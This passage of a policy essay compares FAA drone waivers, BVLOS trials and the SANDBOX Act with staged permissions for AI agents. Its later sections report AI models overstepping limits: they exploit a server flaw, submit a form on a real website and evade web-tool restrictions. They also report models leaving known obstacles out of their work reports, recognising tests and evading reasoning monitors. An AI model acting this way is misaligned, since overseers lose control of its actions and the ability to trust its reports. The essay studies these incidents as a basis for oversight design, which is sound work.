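Two participants made 95% of all the BVLOS flights, so the total is much better evidence about their routes, drones and crews than about BVLOS flight in general.

### Counting approvals

More favorably for the FAA, the 2025 audit reports that the agency's approvals for BVLOS operations rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. The trade publication Commercial UAV News treated this count of approvals as a count of waivers, calling it "a dramatic increase in BVLOS waivers".

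The audit's 26,870 approvals cannot each be a separate waiver. McNabb reports from the same audit that the FAA had issued 190 BVLOS waivers to 134 operators by October 2024. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows* gives an industry count of 203 in 2024 alone. The two counts differ, perhaps because one omits expired or replaced waivers, but both are roughly a hundred times smaller than the audit's figure. That figure also includes air carrier certificates and exemptions, but the FAA has certified only a handful of drone carriers, so the certificates cannot explain the gap. The 26,870 approvals probably count individual operations flown under a much smaller number of permissions. In that case they measure how much BVLOS flying the FAA allowed rather than how often it examined a safety case.

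### What 763 flights can prove

Suppose that none of the BEYOND flights hit another aircraft. How much would that tell the FAA about the risk?

If flights are independent and each has the same chance *p* of a collision, the chance of *n* flights with no collision is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* would make a clean record surprising, so a statistician can consider any *p* implausible if it gives a clean record less than a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 puts that limit at roughly 3/*n*, which is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

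For 48,383 flights, 3/*n* is about 1 in 16,000. For 763 flights it is 1 in 254.

A delivery company with 40 drones, each making ten flights a day, would have a collision about every 40 days at a risk of 1 in 16,000, and about three every two days at a risk of 1 in 254. Nobody thinks drones are as dangerous as the second figure, but 763 flights without a collision could not rule it out by themselves. Even a risk of 1 in 16,000 is far higher than would be acceptable in aviation. Showing by this method that the risk is below one in a million would take three million flights without a collision.

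Only the smaller number is direct evidence about collisions in unobserved flight. When an observer is watching the sky, a record without collisions may mean that the drone's sensors work, or that the observer spotted the crop-sprayer and the pilot landed the drone. The 48,383 flights are still good evidence about other things, such as whether the drones hold their course and keep their radio links.

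The calculation's assumptions are also too optimistic. Flights by the same drone over the same quiet corridor are neither independent nor representative of a city, and there must be a lot of repetition when two participants make 95% of the BVLOS flights. But the FAA can learn far more per flight than the calculation allows, without waiting for collisions, by testing a sensor against hundreds of staged encounters or studying near misses. The quality of the records therefore matters at least as much as the number of flights.

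### From the trials to the rule

Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* describes several problems that auditors found in the FAA's records. The FAA recorded one operator's BVLOS flights as having an observer, but the operator told the auditors that they had none. For another operator, the FAA and the lead participant had different numbers of flights. The FAA had also filed some operators under the wrong programme. The first problem matters most because it affects the count of unobserved flights, which is the figure most needed to write a rule for them.

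The FAA did not combine BVLOS data from all its programmes and offices, so nobody could search the whole record for trends. Collecting data on social and economic benefits had been one of BEYOND's goals, but the agency stopped doing so after the team writing the rule decided it did not need the data.

The inspector general made seven recommendations, including new targets, a single searchable store of flight data and a better way of checking it. The FAA agreed with all seven, said it was buying software to automate data transfers, and planned to finish by 31 May 2026. In March 2026 the deputy inspector general, Mitch Behm, told Congress that the FAA "is not using comprehensive data from across the Agency to inform rulemaking" (Behm, 2026, *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*). He was restating the 2025 findings and did not report whether the FAA had since acted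 on them.

The Department of Transportation, which Behm's office audits, gives a more favorable account. In a press release of 27 August, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Major Expansion of FAA BEYOND* (2026), it credits BEYOND with data that "informed the FAA's upcoming BVLOS rule" and announces up to eight more lead participants for the second phase. Daleo (2026) reports in *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* that the FAA is also changing the performance targets.

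Both accounts can be true, since the people drafting a rule can learn from some flights without being able to analyse all of them. But Kratsios's account holds only if the trials were "necessary", which is a much stronger claim than that they "informed" the rule. The trials clearly helped the FAA get better at granting permission. The auditors found that the waiver process had "significantly improved" during BEYOND, and the average time to certify a drone air carrier fell from two and a half years to between six and eight months. In July 2024 the FAA let several companies fly BVLOS in the same airspace in North Texas for the first time. There is much less evidence that the trials resolved the hardest question in the proposed rule, which is how a drone with no observer should avoid an aircraft that does not broadcast its position.

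### The SANDBOX Act

Cruz announced the SANDBOX Act at the same hearing, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Under the bill, a company that develops or uses AI could request a waiver or modification of a federal regulation that hinders it. OSTP would run the programme, so Kratsios was endorsing a power for the office he directs.

The bill borrows the general idea of the FAA's waivers but changes most of the terms.

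| Term | Part 107 waiver | SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | A drone operator | A developer or user of AI |
| Rules covered | Ten listed provisions | Federal regulations that the applicant identifies as obstacles |
| Test | The FAA must find that the flight can be safe | A written agreement must make the participant responsible for reducing health and consumer risks |
| Decision | The FAA | The agency responsible for the rule, which the White House can override |
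| No answer after 90 days | The rule still applies | Silence counts as approval |
| Length | No standard lifetime | Two years, renewable |

The biggest change from the FAA's process is treating an agency's silence as approval. If the FAA misses its 90-day target for deciding on a waiver request, the flight remains prohibited. The agency received about 16 requests a day in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, some only two sentences long. If silence had counted as approval, any request that staff didn't reach in time would have been approved automatically.

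The provision addresses a real problem. GAO recommended that the FAA explain more clearly how applicants could satisfy its requirements, and a company that cannot fly until it gets an answer bears the burden of any delay. The bill would shift that burden to the people the waived rule protects. Requiring a written yes or no, with reasons, by a deadline would address most of the delay without suspending a rule that nobody had reviewed.

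The White House override would give one office the power to settle disputes, which might have spared drone companies the contradictory answers they got from different parts of the FAA. But that office, OSTP, has a declared mission of speeding up American AI, and it could overrule the agencies that know medicines, banking or aircraft. Agencies that expect to be overruled have less reason to spend months on a careful refusal.

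On paper, the fixed term improves on Part 107 because it forces someone to reconsider each waiver. But the drone trials show that temporary arrangements can last much longer than planned. A three-year pilot became a four-year programme, since extended to 2029, by which time the FAA will have been running trials for twelve years. Renewable AI waivers could also be extended repeatedly if the only condition for renewal is that nothing has visibly gone wrong. As with the 763 flights, two years without a visible problem may be very weak evidence of safety if few people used the product or a human checked its output throughout.

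Supporters argue that old regulations often fit new technology badly and that regulators cannot fix them without seeing the technology in use. Kratsios uses drones to make this argument, and he is right about the poor fit, since Congress and the FAA had to relax rules written for pilots in cockpits before anyone could fly a camera drone commercially. Cruz adds that the United States is in a race with China, and that entrepreneurs need room to build "within a defined space bounded by guardrails for safety and accountability".

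Consumer advocates see the guardrails as the bill's weak point, and one group, Public Citizen, objected that the bill would treat the public as test subjects. Cruz has answered this sort of criticism by saying that a sandbox "is not a free pass", since consumer protection, negligence and copyright law would still apply and conduct that is illegal without AI would stay illegal with it. That last assurance is hard to reconcile with a bill meant to let participants do things that a federal regulation forbids. Many of the laws that would still apply provide compensation after an injury, whereas a Part 107 waiver sets conditions before the drone takes off.

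## Staged permission for AI agents and where the drone comparison fails

Kratsios and Cruz used drones to argue for relaxing existing regulations. The drone record can also inform decisions about how much an AI agent may do before a person has to check its work. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. Researchers have proposed expanding an agent's permission in ways that resemble the FAA's route from supervised flight to waivers to a general rule, although they did not get the idea from drones.

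### Levels and certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the role left to the user. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that ExxonMobil developed for its own agents, which grades how much an organisation allows an agent to do. Both frameworks have five levels.

| Level | The user's role (Feng and colleagues) | What the agent may do (Zheng and colleagues) |
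|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Carry out one bounded task when a person asks |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the work and can take over | Give advice, which people act on |
| 3 | Consultant: gives feedback while the agent plans and acts | Carry out multi-step work under supervision |
| 4 | Approver: helps when the agent gets stuck and signs off consequential actions | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving each step |
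| 5 | Observer: can read the logs and switch the agent off | Make its own decisions within a policy that people set beforehand |

The rows do not match exactly. An agent that waits for a signature before each consequential action is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale but level 3 on Zheng and colleagues' scale. A regulator who wrote "level 4" into a rule would have to specify which scale it referred to.

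Both papers treat autonomy as a choice, separate from what the agent is capable of. Zheng and colleagues grade capability on its own five-level scale and use that grade to set the maximum autonomy level. Reviewers then lower the level until the risk is acceptable. One ExxonMobil agent finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole job unsupervised, but the company keeps it at level 3 because a bad repair could corrupt data that other systems use. Another agent only advises engineers, who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year, because nobody can undo the choice of a wrongly sized part once it is down a well. The company can raise or lower an agent's level later without reassessing its capability. Zheng and colleagues give no failure rates for either agent and leave evaluation of the framework to future work.

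Part 107 makes the same distinction between capability and permission. In 2016 a drone could already follow a programmed route out of its pilot's sight, but the FAA did not allow it.

Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates". An outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with a given model, set of tools and working environment. The developer would submit an "autonomy case" with evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. An autonomy case resembles the safety case in a waiver application but proves less. It shows only that the agent involves its user as much as the developer claims, and even an agent that asks before every action can do damage if its user approves every request.

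Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by letting it attempt a set of tasks alone, then giving it more help in each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. This measures how much help the agent needs to finish its work, but it is weaker evidence about whether the agent will stop before a risky step it could take alone.

Neither paper builds on drone rules. Feng and colleagues compare their certificates to those that secure websites, and Zheng and colleagues discuss the levels of driving automation. Kratsios and the Libertas Institute cite drones, but to support regulatory waivers. The comparison between drone rules and staged permission for agents therefore rests on their shared structure.

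### A constructed example: a coding agent

A hypothetical company runs a ticket-booking website and uses a coding agent to maintain the software. The company grants the agent's permissions itself, without a regulator.

At first, the agent edits a separate copy of the code, and an engineer reads every change before it goes live. The company keeps all earlier versions, so it can undo a bad change. Zheng and colleagues give this kind of work as an example of a reversible action, in contrast to sending commands to a chemical plant. This stage corresponds to flying a drone within visual line of sight.

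After a few months, the engineers are spending hours approving routine updates to libraries, the ready-made components that most software contains. The company grants a named exception to its review rule. On one service, the agent may release library updates without prior review, provided that:

- the update passes the automated tests;
- it goes to 1% of customers first;
- a separate system restores the old version if errors rise;
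- the agent stays out of the payment code and cannot change its own permissions.

The exception lapses after 90 days, or sooner if the company changes the model. It works like the BVLOS waiver in the power-line example, with a named rule, a confined area and a plan for failure. As with the drone, a person must always be able to intervene.

If the agent makes 20 releases a day and none of the 1,800 in those 90 days causes a serious fault, the company can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the risk per release is below 1 in 600. At 20 releases a day, that limit still allows about one serious fault a month. The months of reviewed changes add little to this evidence, just as flights with observers were weak evidence about flights without them.

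If the company is satisfied, it replaces the exception with a general rule. Any team may then let an approved agent release routine updates, up to a daily cap, to any service the company has classed as lower-risk. One manager answers for the whole operation, and one engineer may watch several agents. This is close to Part 108, with its accepted drone designs, population map, fleet caps and operations supervisor. Updates to the payment system would need separate approval, much as flights over a dense city would need a certificate instead of a permit.

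Zheng and colleagues might put all three stages at level 3, because their definition allows unapproved actions if people can reverse them or limit the damage. A company could therefore remove most of its human checks without changing its agent's level, so the conditions matter more than the level number.

### Flight starts from a ban

Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and former deputy US chief technology officer, uses Part 107 in *Regulation and Anti-Regulation* as an example of a regulation that increases freedom. He argues that because the law forbids flight by default, a rule permitting some flights lets companies do more. A commenter objected that the ban is itself a regulation, so Part 107 only removed part of it. Felten accepted this but maintained that the rule expanded what people could legally do.

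Unlike commercial drone operators, companies do not usually need the government's permission to let software act for them, for example by changing their website. A licensing scheme for agents would therefore take away a freedom they already have. Some critics think permission was the wrong approach even for drones. Ravich (2018), a former drone company lawyer, argues in the law review article *Grounding Innovation* that commercial drones should be a "permissionless innovation". Regulators would allow flights broadly, deal with careless operators afterwards, and bear the burden of proof for any restriction imposed in advance. If that is right for aircraft, which can fall on people, the case for it seems even stronger for software.

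But an agent can do little without access to accounts, servers and data, and that access usually is banned until the owner grants it. The booking company takes away nobody's freedom when it decides in stages what an agent may do on the company's servers. Punishment afterwards also has limits. Another commenter on Felten's post pointed out that if a drone goes into an airliner's engine, bankrupting the drone's owner with lawsuits will not bring back the people killed.

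This is a good argument for system owners to grant agents permission in stages, and for regulators to do the same in fields where the law already requires approval. It does not justify a general licence for agents, which would need a separate argument. A waiver scheme such as the SANDBOX Act cannot create such a licence, because it can only relax existing rules.

### Measurable limits and open-ended actions

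A drone's height, weight and speed are easy to measure and closely related to the harm it can do. Software has no equivalent measurements. Even the size of a change is a poor guide to harm, since a one-character mistake can take down a website and a rewrite of ten thousand lines of comments changes nothing that customers see.

Manheim and Homewood argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) that preventing failures requires either clearly defined limits or a person judging in real time what to allow. Crews may use an aircraft autopilot only within defined limits of altitude, speed and weather. Manheim and Homewood think such controls are impossible to design with current methods when the context changes or the range of possible actions is open-ended. An agent with a web browser and a broad goal works in nearly those conditions.

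The company can instead limit what the agent has to work with. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from "agency", the capacity to act, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision and do very little harm. In the booking example, releasing each update to 1% of customers first caps the damage before anyone notices a problem, roughly as a weight limit does for a drone. This works for a broken page or a wrong price but badly for leaked personal data, because the company cannot take back leaked records, even if they cover only 1% of customers. The drone model therefore suits an agent with a narrow job and few tools much better than it suits a general assistant.

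### Models that change after approval

One-time acceptance of a design, as Part 108 proposes for drones, works only while the design stays much the same. AI models change quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the model of that name on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the next version, followed on 17 November, less than eleven weeks later.

An update can also make one behaviour worse while leaving most others unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists among the card's main findings that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model acts as people intend) but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A supervisor who had learned to trust the old model's reports would have less reason to trust the new models' reports.

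Feng and colleagues anticipate this by suggesting that a change to the model, its tools or its environment could invalidate a certificate. The developer would then have to renew it, with a quicker route for minor changes. Drones change too, and Ravich quotes a drone executive saying that new abilities "just appear overnight" through software upgrades. Retesting an agent also costs less than retesting an aircraft, because the booking company could test a new model on last quarter's updates before giving it access to the live site.

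Deciding which changes are minor is difficult. When a manufacturer fits a new motor, engineers have a fair idea which flight tests to repeat. But retraining a model may alter its behaviour on tasks that nobody meant to change, so a certifier would have to run broad tests before calling the change minor, and the quicker route would then save less time.

### Seeing an agent is not understanding it

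A pilot who can see a drone knows most of what matters for avoiding a collision. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 primer from the research institute Data Society, explains why watching an AI agent is harder and sets four conditions for effective oversight: people must know what the system can do and how it fails, observe what it is doing, control what it may do, and be able to intervene in time. A pause button lets users intervene in time only if they can tell when to press it.

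Agents often produce a full record that few people could use. In one study that Passi and Singh describe, a team of five agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. They exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, so checking one answer meant reading a record as long as a research paper.

An agent can also reach a correct answer by a bad method. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to average the speed of each fruit fly in a video and then average across the group. The agent used one fly's speed for the whole group. That speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the test. The researchers found the shortcut only when they retraced the agent's steps.

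This weakens the first stage of the booking example. Manheim and Homewood argue that people cannot meaningfully oversee a language model's changes to complex software in real time, because even the developers often do not understand the effects. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will start accepting requests without scrutiny. If either problem arises, months of approved changes are poor evidence for granting the exception, because the engineer was a less effective safeguard than a drone pilot with a clear view.

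Better checks can make up some of the difference. One researcher in the same laboratory plots the positions of a walking fly's left and right legs, which should alternate. If they don't, the analysis has gone wrong, though the plot can still look right even if every label is off by one video frame. For code, Manheim and Homewood accept that automated tests and formal proofs can do some of what a person watching cannot. The company could also test its reviewers by hiding known faults among the agent's changes and counting how many they catch. The FAA likewise wanted validated data before letting cameras replace the pilot's eyes.

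The problem also affects Part 107, which relies on one person watching one machine, more than Part 108, which would spread responsibility. Passi and Singh similarly want companies that build agents and organisations that deploy them to share the work of oversight, because users often get the blame for failures they had no practical way to prevent.

### Agents that work around limits

Unlike a drone, which may drift across a geofence, an AI agent sometimes looks for a way around its limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident involving its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some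 cases involved US government websites. Anthropic found that the real-world impact was minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, which amounts to a return to a lower stage of permission.

An agent that recognises tests is a bigger problem, because each stage relies on the record from the stage before. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects that future versions will always know unless there is a change of course, which is a much stronger claim than the card's. Even occasional recognition matters, because if an agent behaves better when it detects a test, a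 clean record partly reflects how well it detects tests. The FAA's experience is little help here, because no waiver applicant had to show that its drone would fly the same way when nobody was checking.

Developers can reduce this behaviour through training. OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their authorisation when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement is large, but the evidence for it is another test. Monitoring real use avoids some of this circularity. OpenAI monitors all external use in which GPT-6 Astra operates tools, but acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

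It is more dependable to enforce limits outside the agent. The booking company can keep the payment system's password away from the agent and have a separate system restore old versions. It should also narrow the agent's permission after any attempt to get around a limit, even one that does no damage, much as aviation investigators study near misses. These measures protect the company only from routes its engineers have thought of, and Anthropic's incidents include some that would be easy to overlook.

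### Ten years against eleven weeks

More than ten years after Part 107 took effect, the FAA still had no final rule for BVLOS flight. AI permissions could not take that long. Even the FAA's 90-day target for a single waiver is longer than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a certifier with the same target could approve a model after its successor had arrived. The FAA's use of AI to review applications may help, but faster reviews would not have settled the dispute over which aircraft must give way.

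One way to handle this is to attach the permission to its conditions instead of to a particular model. The booking company can keep its rule about releasing to 1% of customers first through many changes of model, provided that each new model passes the tests before it takes over.

Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models in 2026 shows how quickly a company can move through stages when it sets them itself. In April, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because its capabilities had increased too much, and used the model in a defensive programme instead. Only a handful of organisations had access, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that send queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. These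 safeguards served much the same purpose as the standard conditions that replaced night-flight waivers.

But Anthropic's stages limited who could use the model and what help they could get from it, not how much it could do without a person's approval. The April release was therefore more like the FAA's choice of ten participants for its first drone trials than FedEx's step-by-step move to unobserved flight at Memphis. Anthropic was also judging its own product, whereas the FAA judges other people's.

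The government still intervened. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), published six days after the public release, reports that a dispute with the White House had taken Anthropic's models offline. The administration had earlier threatened export controls after learning that a foreign entity, which it linked to the Chinese Communist Party, had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had revoked that access without being threatened. Axios attributes the shutdown to personality clashes, which testing would not have prevented.
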